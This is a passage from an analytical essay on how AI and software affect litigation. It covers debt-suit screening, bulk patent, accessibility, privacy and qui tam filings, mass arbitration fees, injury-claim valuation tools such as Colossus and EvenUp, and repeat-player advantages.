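Court staff might gain more or less than the students did. They have more experience, but they may have as little as four minutes per case, and they don't normally use the detailed checklist that both groups had. They might also start to trust the assistant too much after months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study inside the court, which should also show whether judges reject more cases once the software has pointed out the defects.

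If they do, debtors will get a limited benefit. In the first sample, a perfect check would have prevented or reduced the judgment in at most eight cases out of 100. In most of the other defective cases, the debt buyer could correct its papers and ask again, and AI makes those corrections cheaper too. The assistant also can check only what the debt buyer has filed. It can detect a missing date, but not that the debtor paid last year or that a process server lied about delivering the papers, so Esther Roman would still have needed somebody to tell her about the suit.

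Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar assistant might help court staff with evictions, where they have to compare the landlord's claim with the lease and the rent records, but this hasn't been tested. Landlord and tenant suits rose sharply after the pandemic, but according to NCSC they seemed to be levelling off in 2025, while debt suits were still climbing. Debt buyers can bring more suits by buying more debts, which landlords can't do because they can evict only their own tenants.

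## What happens when claims can be found and filed by the thousand?

A debt buyer starts with a list of people who owe money, but most accusers first have to find out whom they can sue. Software now does part of that search by comparing patents, websites, loan records and other public data, and law firms file the resulting claims in large numbers. The pressure on a defendant depends on how many of those claims it faces. If a thousand suits are spread across a thousand shops, each shop has one to answer, but a thousand claims against one company can cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars before anybody considers whether they are true.

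### Matching patents to products

A patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the elements of an invention. A product infringes the patent only if it has every element of at least one claim. Before suing, the owner's lawyers usually prepare a claim chart, a table that matches each element with evidence that the product has it, such as a page from the manual. According to XLSCOUT's *Patent Infringement*, a chart used to take a lawyer 10 to 20 hours, and AI cuts this to a few hours, including review. At Arbel's average rate, 10 to 20 hours cost $2,920 to $5,840, and patent lawyers usually charge more than average.

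AI could also choose which companies to sue. In *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation*, the law firm Fish & Richardson expects software to read all of an owner's patents, compare them with public technical documents and rank potential defendants before a lawyer has spent an hour on the case. Suits against smaller companies over smaller sums would then become worth bringing.

No data supports this forecast, and both of its sources have a commercial interest. XLSCOUT makes the software. The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026) reports that Fish & Richardson defended more patent cases in 2025 than any other firm and has launched an AI tool. Most other figures on found claims also come from law firms and vendors that offer to protect companies from them.

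Patent suits rose by almost a fifth in 2025 to 4,547, the most in ten years, according to the Global Legal Post. Much of the growth came from non-practising entities, which own patents but don't make products. They sued 2,236 defendants, up 18.7 per cent, according to RPX's *Q4 in Review* (2026).

But a change at the Patent Office explains the rise in lawsuits by non-practising entities better than AI does. A company accused of infringement can ask the office to review whether the patent is valid, and judges often pause the suit during the review. From March 2025 the office turned down many more of these requests. JD Supra's *Patent Trolls* (2025) names this as perhaps the main reason for the rise.

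Patent owners who file many small suits filed fewer in early 2026, which is not what we would expect if cheap claim charts were driving the growth in filings. Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026) reports that first-quarter filings were 21.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, mostly because high-volume filers pulled back. Cedar Lane Technologies, for example, filed 52 suits in 2025 but only 10 in the first months of 2026. Filings then recovered to 1,166 in the third quarter, 650 of them from non-practising entities, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). AI may well be helping some of these owners, but the filing counts don't show that it caused either the rise or the recovery.

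### Scanning websites

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses that serve the public to accommodate disabled customers, and many judges apply it to websites. An accuser at home can use a free program to check a site in seconds for common faults, such as pictures without the written descriptions that a blind person's screen reader needs.

Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw who defend businesses, counted 3,117 federal suits over inaccessible websites in 2025, up 27 per cent from 2,452 the year before. That is still fewer than the 3,255 filed in 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released. Launey and Vu attribute the recent rise to lawyers new to the field and don't mention AI.

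The pattern across states also suggests that lawyers and judges matter more than software, since lawyers in all of these states could use the same AI. Suits in Florida's federal courts rose from 470 to 961, while those in New York's fell from 1,564 to 1,021. Federal judges in New York had started to demand more detail about how a website had harmed the accuser, so many accusers went to state courts instead. California's federal courts received only four suits, because appeals courts there have held that the Act doesn't cover businesses that exist only online.

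There is more reason to suspect AI when people sue without a lawyer. In the first nine months of 2025 they filed 1,867 federal suits under this part of the Act, which covers buildings as well as websites. They had filed 1,774 in all of 2024, so the monthly rate rose by 40 per cent. Vu (2025) believes most of the self-represented people the firm encounters use AI, judging partly by their fake citations and the speed of their briefs. This fits the wider growth in self-represented suits, but we can't tell from a defence lawyer's impression how many people would have sued without AI.

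Lawyers still bring most of these cases, and a single firm can account for most of a state's total. In the first half of 2026, the federal courts received 5,006 disability-access suits of all kinds, up 9 per cent on a year earlier. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) found that one firm had filed 336 of the 505 suits in Illinois.

Websites can also break privacy law. A program can open a page, click "reject all" on the cookie banner and record whether the browser still sends data to advertisers. The law firm DarrowEverett describes plaintiffs' firms that use automated scanning to find sites that do this. Most of the resulting suits rely on a California wiretapping law from 1967, which allows damages of $5,000 for each violation, so a small shop with 10,000 Californian visitors could in theory owe $50 million.

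Federal suits over cookie banners rose from four in late 2024 to 40 in 2025 and 49 in roughly the first four months of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cookie Banner Privacy Suit Surge Puts Website Operators on Edge* (2026). Plaintiffs filed more than 1,000 suits under the California law as a whole in 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CIPA Plaintiffs Target Cookie Banners*. Privacy suits of all kinds rose from 1,799 in 2022 to 3,414 in 2025, according to *IAPP 2026 Privacy Litigation Report* (2026), a summary by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software.

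In August 2024 Illinois limited the damages under its privacy law on fingerprints and face scans to one award per person. Suits under that law fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, while other privacy suits rose, and Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #4* (2026) suggests that lawyers moved to laws with more generous damages. AI was still as good at finding violations in Illinois, so the number of violations that lead to a suit seems to depend on the money available.

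Lawyers hardly need to search for claims over data breaches. American states require companies to tell people when somebody steals their data, and several states publish the notices. A law firm only has to watch the list and find a customer who received a letter. IAPP's *Understanding emerging digital litigation trends in the US* (2026) reports that Hannah Levin, a defence lawyer, put the number of class actions over data breaches in 2025 at more than 3,000. That figure and the 1,000 wiretapping suits add up to more than the 3,414 privacy suits of all kinds, so these counts must use different definitions. AI can sort the notices and draft a complaint within hours, but none of the counts separates its effect from that of more breaches or more law firms.

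### Fraud suits built from public data

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf when somebody has defrauded it. This is called a "qui tam" suit. The accused can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the person who sued typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers.

These accusers used to be mostly insiders, such as a bookkeeper who had seen false invoices. Many are now data miners, who look for odd patterns in public data and often have no connection with the company (Maxman and St. Julien, 2026, *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement*). For example, the government has published data about businesses that received pandemic loans. A data miner might compare the size of each loan with the number of employees the business reports elsewhere, then sue the businesses that seem to have borrowed too much.

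Qui tam suits rose from 980 in fiscal year 2024 to 1,297 in 2025, both records at the time, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. In the first seven months of the next fiscal year, to the end of April 2026, the department received over 780 more. Data miners have filed more than 45 per cent of the suits since fiscal year 2024, according to the department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026).

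The case for AI as a cause is stronger here than for patents or websites. The department, which receives all these complaints, attributes much of the increase to data miners and expects many of the best to use the latest AI models. In *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026), defence lawyer Scott Marrah says that allegations which once filled a paragraph now take up 10 to 20 pages with citations. But data miners can compare two public spreadsheets without a language model, and nobody has counted how many use one.

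Many of the suits seem weak. The government has recently pursued only about 22 per cent of all qui tam suits, including those by insiders. It has won or settled about 840 cases over pandemic loans, and more than three-quarters of the defendants were in cases it started itself, with access to data that the public can't see.

The department's review partly protects the accused, because a qui tam complaint stays secret and the accused doesn't have to answer it while the government investigates. But an investigation can be expensive too. Marrah told Bantz about a client who received a government subpoena because officials had misread data that made the company look unusual. The officials accepted the explanation, but the client still had to respond to the subpoena.

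If the government declines a case, the data miner can continue alone. Douglas Baruch, another defence lawyer, worries that well-funded data miners will do this, and says some companies can't afford to respond. But some declined cases are good ones. The TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that declined cases produced $2.29 billion in a single year.

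### Many suits, one for each defendant

In all these areas the law firm or data miner is the repeat player. It can build a scanner once and use it on thousands of targets, while a target may be in court for the first time. Those who regularly file website accessibility cases mainly sue small businesses, according to Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2025).

Each shop on the firm's list faces only the cost of defending its own case, however many others are sued. If that takes a lawyer 20 hours, or $5,840, the owner saves money by settling for $4,000, even if the claim is weak. If 300 owners do the same, the law firm and its clients collect $1.2 million. A scanner makes this business larger, but each settlement still depends on the nuisance value of a single suit.

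The shop's owner can run the same free scanner first and fix what it finds, which leaves the firm with less to sue over. This works for missing picture descriptions and faulty cookie banners, but not for a patent the owner has never heard of or a loan from 2020.

Filing in bulk is especially cheap if one complaint can name many defendants. Owners of patents and designs file such complaints against online sellers they accuse of copying their products. In the last three months of 2025, these suits added 928 defendants, more than all other patent suits combined, according to RPX. Some complaints name hundreds of sellers, though several shops may belong to the same person. Many sellers never answer and lose by default, as debtors do. At the current federal fee, one complaint against 200 sellers costs $411 to file, or about $2 per seller, while separate complaints would cost $82,200.

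Judges have started to object. In August 2025 John Kness, a federal judge in Illinois, criticised the "deluge" of these cases and held that the accusers had improperly joined unrelated sellers in one suit. The next month the chief federal judge in New Jersey limited each complaint to sellers under the same operator. RPX thinks these orders may help explain why the number of defendants has fallen. Accusers who must file separately also pay a filing fee for each suit, which AI can't reduce.

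A judge can also restrict a lawyer who files weak suits in bulk. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas barred the patent lawyer William Ramey and his firm from filing patent suits in the district without permission. Cisco, one of the companies sued, had asked for the order two years earlier. Ramey has appealed.

### Thousands of claims against one company

Mass arbitration puts much more pressure on a single defendant. It grew out of contract terms that companies wrote to protect themselves. Under these terms, customers or workers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and to bring them individually instead of in a class action, where one person sues on behalf of a group. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

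Few people will spend weeks pursuing a $200 claim alone, so these terms used to prevent most small claims. To make the terms easier to defend in court, many companies agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees. Law firms then realised that they could recruit thousands of people and file an individual claim for each of them, and the company would owe a fee for every claim.

Suppose 10,000 customers file similar claims and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) appoints the arbitrators directly. The table shows what each side would pay under the AAA's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026).

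| Cost of 10,000 claims | Customers | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for opening the cases | $775,000 | $1,375,000 |
| Fees for appointing arbitrators | $500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| **Total before anyone considers the merits** | **$1,275,000** | **$5,875,000** |
| Fees for scheduling the final stage | $0 | $6,000,000 |
| Five hours of an arbitrator's time per case | $0 | $15,000,000 |

If each claim is worth $200, together they are worth $2 million. The company could pay every customer in full, including those with no case, for about a third of what it would have to spend before an arbitrator considers the first claim. Even if it wins, it normally can't recover the fees unless the arbitrator finds a claim patently frivolous or meant to harass.

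People on both sides agree that mass arbitration puts pressure on companies through its fees. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog written from the companies' point of view, calls the cost of arbitration the claimants' main leverage. Class Action U, a website that recruits claimants, tells them the fees can encourage a company to settle.

### Uber, DoorDash and Amazon

In 2018 about 12,500 Uber drivers filed claims that the company should have treated them as employees. Uber's share of the filing fees was $1,500 per claim, or almost $19 million in total. By late that year it had paid the fees for only 296 claims. Before selling shares to the public in 2019, Uber told investors that it had agreed to settle with most of the more than 60,000 drivers who had filed or threatened such claims, and that it expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million.

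DoorDash, a food delivery company, faced similar claims from its couriers and also refused to pay the fees. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them. Its fees came to about $9.5 million, or $1,900 per courier. DoorDash had asked Alsup to wait while it tried to settle the claims through a class action. He refused and called the request hypocrisy, because DoorDash's own contract banned class actions.

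Uber faced a second wave of arbitration claims after it dropped delivery fees for orders from Black-owned restaurants in 2020. About 31,000 customers claimed that the policy discriminated against people who ordered from other restaurants. The arbitration fees came to about $92 million, and Uber sued the American Arbitration Association to reduce them. A New York appeals court refused in 2022, pointing out that Uber had chosen to ban class actions.

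More than 75,000 people filed arbitration claims against Amazon, alleging that its Echo speakers had recorded them without consent. The claims exposed the company to tens of millions of dollars in fees. In 2021 Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its terms, so that customers could sue in court, including through class actions.

These companies could all afford lawyers. The claims became a problem because the companies had to pay a fee for each one, and their own contracts prevented them from dealing with the claims together. All of this happened before ChatGPT, when law firms could already produce tens of thousands of claims with templates, online forms and advertising.

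### How companies reduced the bill

The arbitration bodies changed their fees after companies complained. Under the AAA's earlier rules, a company would have paid $15.375 million to get 10,000 claims to the stage that now costs $5.875 million, according to Goodwin (2024). That is a cut of 62 per cent, or $950 per claim. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor calls the reduction modest, at about $700 for a case with a one-day hearing. The two savings are similar in dollars, but eight hours of an arbitrator's time add $2,400 to the bill, so the saving is a much smaller share of the total when a case reaches a hearing.

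The larger fees are also now due later. When the claims arrive, the company pays only $8,125, however many there are, and the claimants together pay $3,125. One "process arbitrator" can then deal with objections that affect the whole group before the larger fees are due. This arbitrator can also send claims to a small claims court or have them decided on documents alone, as Fenwick's *AAA Issues Updates to Consumer Mass Arbitration Rules and Fee Schedule* explains. The claimants' lawyers must confirm that the details of every claim are true to the best of their knowledge. According to JD Supra, this rule targets claims for people who were never the company's customers.

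Many companies have also rewritten their contracts, for example by adding batching clauses, under which arbitrators hear a few test cases while the remaining claimants wait. Business Law Today's *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration* recommends considering test cases followed by mediation, which could settle the rest without thousands of hearings.

Courts have accepted some of these changes and rejected others:

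- **Verizon** allowed only ten claims from the same law firm to proceed at a time. In *MacClelland v. Cellco Partnership* (2022), a federal judge in California refused to enforce the contract, noting that 2,712 claims could take 156 years.
- **Live Nation**, which owns Ticketmaster, chose an arbitration company whose rules let the results of test cases bind other customers who had no chance to take part. A federal appeals court rejected the arrangement in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024).
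- **Starz**, a streaming service, benefited when an arbitration body combined more than 7,000 claims before one arbitrator. A customer who wanted her own case objected, but the same appeals court sided with Starz in *Jones v. Starz Entertainment* (2025).

An arbitrator who hears everyone's claims together saves the company thousands of fees and still lets each customer take part. Live Nation's rules, by contrast, saved the fees partly by leaving most customers out.

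### Recruiting and checking claimants

Cheap drafting matters less in mass arbitration than in an ordinary suit because the claims are nearly identical. If a lawyer spends 100 hours preparing the legal argument and a template at $292 an hour, the work costs $29,200, or less than $3 for each of 10,000 claims. The claimants' side also pays $127.50 per claim in AAA fees, so even free drafting would hardly change the total.

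Finding the claimants costs much more than drafting their claims. A law firm has to advertise, explain the case to people who respond, get their signatures and check that they bought the product. Suppose it spends $100 on advertising and $60 on staff time for each person it signs up. If a chatbot conducts the interviews and collects the receipts, cutting staff time to $10 per person, the firm saves $500,000 on 10,000 claims. That is about 17 times as much as it would save if drafting were free.

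Advertising may not get cheaper. A law firm can use AI to write a hundred versions of an advertisement and test which ones work, but its competitors can do the same, and they all bid for the same people's attention.

A chatbot can also sign up the wrong people quickly. That can destroy the claimants' leverage, as Samsung's dispute with about 35,000 phone users shows. The users said Samsung had collected scans of their faces without permission, and the AAA billed the company more than $4 million. Samsung refused to pay, partly because it had compared the list of claimants with its own records and found people who didn't match, including some who had died. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to make Samsung arbitrate because the claimants had submitted a list of names and addresses but no evidence that they had agreements with the company.

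AI makes this kind of comparison cheaper for both sides. The law firm can check receipts and remove duplicates before it files, which makes the remaining claims harder to dismiss. The company can compare the whole list with its sales records as soon as it arrives. The company usually has better data, so a law firm that files 10,000 poorly checked claims takes a greater risk than it would have a few years ago.

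### Mass injury claims

When a drug or device injures many people, each may have a separate claim, because their injuries and medical histories differ. Lawyers call these cases mass torts. American federal courts often send them to one judge for the early stages, and most people who recover money do so through a group settlement.

Law firms also use AI to recruit claimants and check claims in these cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) describes voice chatbots that answer common questions and collect information from potential clients. Asim Badaruzzaman, a lawyer for claimants, finds them fairly good at these narrow tasks but not yet ready for wider use. He also says that AI can put thousands of pages of medical records in date order within minutes, a job he used to send to outside consultants.

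Other programs look for people who don't qualify. The company Theo AI sells large companies a tool that finds incomplete files and signs of fraud, such as identical signatures in several claimants' files. Litigation funders, who pay for cases in return for a share of the winnings, also use it to choose which cases to support. Theo AI says the tool is 95.6 per cent accurate but doesn't explain how it measured this. Even if the figure is right and applies to individual claimants, the tool would misjudge about 440 people in a group of 10,000, and some of them could be injured people with poor records.

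Recruiting claimants by chatbot mainly helps the accusers and their lawyers. It can reach injured people who didn't know they had a claim, but it also lets a firm add thousands of doubtful claims. Defendants are more anxious to settle when there are more claims, particularly if nobody has checked them.

Who benefits from screening depends on the terms of the settlement. Suppose a company pays a fixed $100 million to 10,000 claimants, of whom 3,000 don't qualify. Each gets $10,000. If AI removes the 3,000, the others get almost $14,300 each and the company saves nothing. If the company had instead agreed to pay $10,000 per claimant, removing the 3,000 would save it $30 million and the others would still get $10,000. Samir Parikh, a law professor at Wake Forest University, emphasised the first effect, telling Bloomberg Government that money for weak claims comes at the expense of strong ones.

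Faster screening can also make a large group of claimants less threatening to the defendant. If a lawyer needs three hours to review a file, checking 10,000 files costs about $8.8 million. At half an hour each, it costs about $1.5 million. A company that once had to treat every claim as potentially serious can then make offers to claimants with strong medical evidence and contest the rest.

### When volume alone is enough

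Filing many claims gives the accuser leverage if each extra claim costs the accused much more than it costs the accuser and if nobody can deal with the claims together. Mass arbitration meets both conditions when the contract requires separate hearings. In the example above, each claim costs the customers' side $127.50 and the company $587.50 before anyone considers the merits.

In court, the claimants pay the filing fees instead. If the same 10,000 customers filed separate federal suits, they would owe $4.11 million, and the company would pay the court nothing to answer. If all the suits relied on the same legal theory, a judge could also reject it in one ruling. Amazon's decision to return to court therefore makes sense, although it exposed the company to a class action in which it might have to compensate every customer, including the great majority who would never have filed a claim.

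A company that faces many claims with a common weakness can remove most of the claimants' leverage by getting one decision on that weakness or by checking the claimants against its records. This is harder with mass injuries, because a ruling about one person's illness may not settle another person's claim. A small shop owner doesn't face thousands of claims, but she can't share the cost of a defence with the thousands of other shops that received the same complaint.

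## Do large defendants keep their advantage?

A company that defends thousands of similar claims can use what it learns from one case in the next. Galanter argued in 1974 that this experience helps such repeat players even if judges apply the rules impartially. AI can give their opponents cheap drafting and advice, but not the same experience.

### Why repeat players come out ahead

Part of the advantage exists before any dispute begins. A repeat player writes the contract, demands the deposit and keeps the records it may need later. It also gets to know the court staff. Galanter cites an observer of one small claims court who reported that the clerk scheduled cases to suit the heaviest users and seemed more receptive to a creditor he knew than to an unfamiliar debtor.

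A repeat player can also spread its risk over many cases. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000. She might accept $35,000 to avoid the risk of getting nothing. An insurer with 1,000 claims like hers can expect to lose about half of them at trial and pay roughly $50 million, so the result of any one trial matters little to it. If all 1,000 people accept $35,000, the insurer saves about $15 million and the cost of the trials.

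Finally, a repeat player can try to shape the law by settling the cases in which it expects a bad ruling and fighting those likely to produce a good one. A one-shot litigant usually cares only about the money. Since rulings guide later cases and settlements generally don't, precedents should gradually come to favour the repeat player.

Galanter saw limits to these advantages. Few cases involve disagreement about what the rule is. A claims manager may fight a case that the company ought to settle, because approving a large payment could hurt his career. And a one-shot litigant can fight as hard as she likes without worrying about how the opponent will treat her next time.

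*A Classic at 25* (1999) argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters, or even that the "haves" come out ahead in litigation. But *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (1999) found plenty of research supporting Galanter. Much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations may win more often partly because they have stronger cases.

### The argument from private data

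David and Nora Freeman Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, argue that technology will widen the gap, because the most powerful tools need data that only large defendants have. An insurer knows what it paid in all of its own cases, but the public can't look up what insurers usually pay for a broken leg and three weeks off work. About half of injury claims by people with lawyers settle before anyone files a suit, and many others end with a court record that shows only that the accuser dropped the case.

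The Engstroms' two main examples are Colossus, a program that insurers use to price injuries, and a set of tools developed with Walmart. They think technology-assisted review, which sorts documents for discovery, could help either side.

### How Colossus prices an injury

Insurance adjusters, the employees who handle claims, used to add up an injured person's medical bills and other losses, multiply the total by two or three, and adjust the result based on experience. In the 1990s American insurers began to use Colossus, a program that values injury claims by fixed rules.

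The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes how the program works. The adjuster answers questions about the injury, treatment and prognosis. The program uses about 10,000 rules to convert the answers into severity points, which range from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. It then converts the points into a range of dollar values for pain and suffering, using a different scale for each region. Finally, it adds medical bills and lost wages and reduces the total by any share of the blame the adjuster assigned to the injured person.

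Insurers periodically "tune" the scale, normally by matching it to their recent settlements. In *Low Ball* (2012), Romano and Hunter explain how an insurer can also tune it downwards. Romano was Allstate's chief expert on Colossus before he joined the Consumer Federation of America. If an insurer has been settling a certain injury for $10,000 and divides that figure by 1.25 when it sets the scale, the top of the range becomes $8,000. The bottom is usually 20 per cent lower, or $6,400.

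Other methods are harder to notice. An insurer can leave jury verdicts and large settlements out of the data it uses for tuning, or train adjusters to record a herniated disc as a milder soft-tissue injury. In principle, the range can also fall without a deliberate cut. If the insurer sets the top of the range at its recent average settlement, and adjusters keep settling 5 per cent below the top, the top drops by 5 per cent each time the insurer resets it.

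### Did settlements fall by 20 per cent?

The Engstroms report that insurers using Colossus settled car injury claims for about 20 per cent less. They take this figure from a book that quotes a review by McKinsey, the consulting firm that helped Allstate redesign its claims process. The company that sold Colossus advertised almost the same figure, 19.8 per cent.

A rival seller, ISO, agreed that insurers had saved about 20 per cent in early trials. But according to an ISO paper that Romano and Hunter quote, most companies' savings later fell to between 1 and 7 per cent, as adjusters learned which answers produced the amount they needed to settle a claim. ISO was selling a product that it said would prevent this, so it had a reason to exaggerate the decline. Its explanation is still believable, because an adjuster can't close a file until the claimant accepts an offer.

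A fall in payments doesn't prove that insurers underpaid people. Part of the cut may have come from fraudulent or inflated claims, which the Engstroms think Colossus probably reduced. State regulators examined Allstate in 2009 and 2010, using data on nearly two million claims, and did not identify institutional underpayment, but they didn't review individual claim files, and Romano complains that they never interviewed him. The regulators did find that Allstate had tuned the program inconsistently across regions, according to Claims Journal (2010). Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and to pay $10 million, mainly to train regulators to examine such software.

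The 20 per cent figure is therefore plausible for the first trials, although everyone who reported it had a commercial interest in it. There is much less evidence that the cut lasted. Even a small cut would matter, since taking 3 per cent off a million claims that average $10,000 saves $300 million.

Claimants' lawyers could have refused the low offers and gone to trial, but this was rarely profitable. In 2005 the median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000, which would give the lawyer a fee of about $5,500. At the average rate Arbel cites, that fee covers 19 hours of work, far fewer than a trial usually takes. McKinsey advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law". AI weakens this strategy a little by reducing preparation time, but the lawyer still has to spend days in court.

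### Walmart's tools

In 2018 LegalMation announced that Walmart would use its software for all new lawsuits in several important areas. A lawyer uploads the complaint, and in less than two minutes the software drafts an answer and the first discovery requests. The law firm Ogletree Deakins later adopted it for employment cases and agreed to help develop it.

The claim of a six- to eightfold saving comes from LegalMation's account of a large law firm that used the software in 5,000 employment disputes. The company says the time needed to draft these first documents fell from six to eight hours per case to less than one, including a lawyer's review. IBM's *LegalMation helps legal teams draft high-quality litigation work in minutes* says the work used to take six to ten hours, but IBM isn't independent either, because it supplied the underlying technology. Nobody independent seems to have checked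 these figures, though they are easy to believe now that general chatbots can draft the same documents.

If a company saves five to seven hours of its lawyers' time in each of 5,000 disputes, at $292 an hour, it saves $7.3 million to $10.2 million in total. If a full defence takes 100 hours, though, that is only 5 to 7 per cent of the lawyers' time on each case.

The predictions are harder for an accuser to copy. According to the Engstroms, the software uses the company's past results and legal bills, along with details of the case such as who the accuser's lawyer is, to estimate the likely outcome and the cost of fighting. The company can then settle quickly with people who have strong claims and good lawyers and fight the rest, a result the Engstroms call the "litigation of losers".

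Suppose a company faces 100 claims for $50,000 each. Half have an 80 per cent chance of winning at trial and half have a 20 per cent chance. If an even mixture of 20 claims goes to trial, accusers win ten on average. If the company settles all the strong claims and tries 20 weak ones, they win four. The claims are no weaker than before, but anyone who relies on the verdicts might value an average claim at $10,000 instead of $25,000. Judges in many states also compare damages with past awards for similar injuries, so low awards in weak cases can reduce later ones.

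This argument is convincing in theory, but the Engstroms don't have data on how accurate Walmart's predictions are or whether those predictions have changed any precedents. They note that accusers won 70 per cent of federal cases that reached judgment in 1985 and have won 40 per cent or less in recent decades. Most of that fall happened long before LegalMation existed, and the Engstroms list many other possible causes, including changes in the mix of cases. People with strong claims may also benefit from Walmart's strategy by getting paid sooner.

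### Have accusers caught up?

Arbel thinks a 2024 article by the Engstroms overstated the technology gap between companies and individuals, and that the gap is closing. He points out that even small law firms, which are usually slow to adopt new technology, use AI, and he cites a 2024 survey in which 75 per cent of office and professional workers used AI at work. The later surge in lawsuits by people without lawyers supports his view.

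But his reply is mostly about drafting, reading and advice. A chatbot can explain an insurer's offer to an injured driver, but it has no data on what the insurer paid other people. If it relies on public verdicts, its estimate of her claim may be too low because strong claims rarely reach trial, or too high because newspapers report the biggest awards.

Lawyers for injured people can now buy better information. EvenUp sells software that writes demand letters, which lawyers send to insurers to describe a client's losses and request a sum of money. The company bases its valuations on more than 250,000 data points from verdicts and settlements. According to Sacra, in May 2026 it also began managing cases for law firms before they file suit, including tracking treatment and collecting medical records.

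EvenUp also notes missing documents and gaps in treatment. This could help against Colossus, which prompts adjusters for information about gaps in treatment and recommends more money if the injured person will need further care. A complete letter gives the adjuster more to enter and makes it harder to justify leaving something out.

These tools could weaken the advantage that worries the Engstroms. Galanter noted in 1974 that settlements can work a little like precedents if claimants' lawyers share information about them. A company that serves many law firms can collect far more of this information than lawyers can by talking to each other. Insurers still know much more. The data Allstate gave the regulators covered almost eight times as many claims as EvenUp has data points, and an insurer also knows how much more it would have paid to settle.

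It isn't clear whether the new tools have raised settlements. EvenUp says its letters make claims 69 per cent more likely to settle at the policy limit, which is the most that the accused's insurance will pay. That could mean a rise from 10 to 17 per cent or from 40 to 68 per cent. Law firms may also use the letters mainly for their best claims, which would make the letters look more effective than they are.

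Burge and Smith (2026), who write for insurers, suspect that such sales claims are exaggerated. They calculate what an assumed 10 per cent rise in settlements would cost insurers, but they don't measure whether settlements have risen. They also advise insurers to use AI for their own defence. One company that sells AI tools to claimants' lawyers has raised nearly $400 million and reached a valuation above $2 billion, which shows that investors expect law firms to keep buying. There seems to be no independent study from 2025 or 2026 of whether injured people receive more when their lawyers use these tools.

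### Who would pay for a prediction?

Private data would matter less if both sides could buy the same prediction. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models an independent company that sells a perfect prediction of the trial's outcome. In his model, a single purchase informs both sides. A buyer who likes the prediction shows it to the other side. If the buyer says nothing, the other side knows about the purchase and can tell that the prediction was bad for the buyer.

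Suppose both sides think the accuser has an even chance of winning $20,000. A trial would cost her $2,000 and the accused $6,000. Without AI they settle for $12,000, which is her average award of $10,000 plus half the $4,000 difference in trial costs.

If the accused buys the prediction, there is a 50% chance it shows that the accuser will lose, and she then drops the case. Otherwise he settles for $22,000, because he still wants to avoid an expensive trial. He pays $11,000 on average, so the prediction is worth $1,000 to him. The accuser would be worse off if she bought it.

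If the prediction costs $600, however, they can both gain by settling before he buys it. In Gans's model they settle for $11,300, and the accused pays $700 less because the prediction is available, even though nobody buys it. When both sides share the same beliefs, the option to buy a prediction helps the side that would spend more on a trial. That side may well be a company facing a self-represented person.

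The parties do buy predictions when they disagree enough about who will win. Suppose the accuser puts her chance of winning at 60 per cent and the accused puts it at 40 per cent. She represents herself, and a trial would cost her $300 and him $2,700. Their valuations of the claim differ by $4,000, which is more than the $3,000 they would save by avoiding a trial, so without AI they don't settle. The accused would pay up to $2,220 for the prediction and the accuser up to $1,020. If the price is between those amounts, he buys it and they no longer need a trial.

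Gans expects sellers to offer subscriptions, because parties with the same beliefs would settle to avoid a fee for each case. An insurer or a law firm can spread a subscription over many cases, but a person with one claim can't.

Gans's model assumes that either side can buy the prediction and prove to the other what it is, so it doesn't cover the situation that worries the Engstroms. A company like Walmart makes its predictions from private records. The accuser may not know that these predictions exist, so she learns nothing when the company doesn't disclose them. A low offer could mean that the company expects her to lose, or only that it hopes she will accept.

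### What a one-shot accuser still lacks

Large defendants are losing the advantage of cheaper paperwork. Accusers and their lawyers can now organise medical records, write demand letters and reply to motions for a small fraction of the previous cost. In the contest model, equal savings on both sides would not change who wins, but accusers who had no templates or staff should save more than large defendants.

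She still can't wait as long as the company can, and AI doesn't shorten the wait. If an insurer earns 5 per cent a year on the $50,000 it might owe her, a two-year delay is worth about $5,000 to it. During those two years she may have medical bills to pay and no wages.

The claimant also cannot spread her risk across many cases. A perfect prediction would remove that risk, but a real one that gives her a 70 per cent chance of winning still leaves a 30 per cent chance that she gets nothing. The insurer can accept those odds in every case because its wins and losses average out.

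AI's effect may depend on the size of the claim. Galanter cites 1960s research that found insurers paid too much for small car injury claims and too little for large ones. They overpaid small claims partly because fighting them cost more, while people with large claims accepted less to avoid delay and risk. If AI makes defence cheaper, insurers have less reason to overpay small claims, but people with large claims would still be under pressure to settle for too little.

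## Does cheaper document search help the side that asks or the side that holds the documents?

Lawyers have used machine learning to search documents for well over a decade, so discovery is the longest-running test of how automation affects lawsuits. The side that holds the documents saves money first, because it normally pays to search them. The side that asks for documents gains if judges let it request more, or if it receives more than its lawyers could previously afford to read.

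### Why the costs are lopsided

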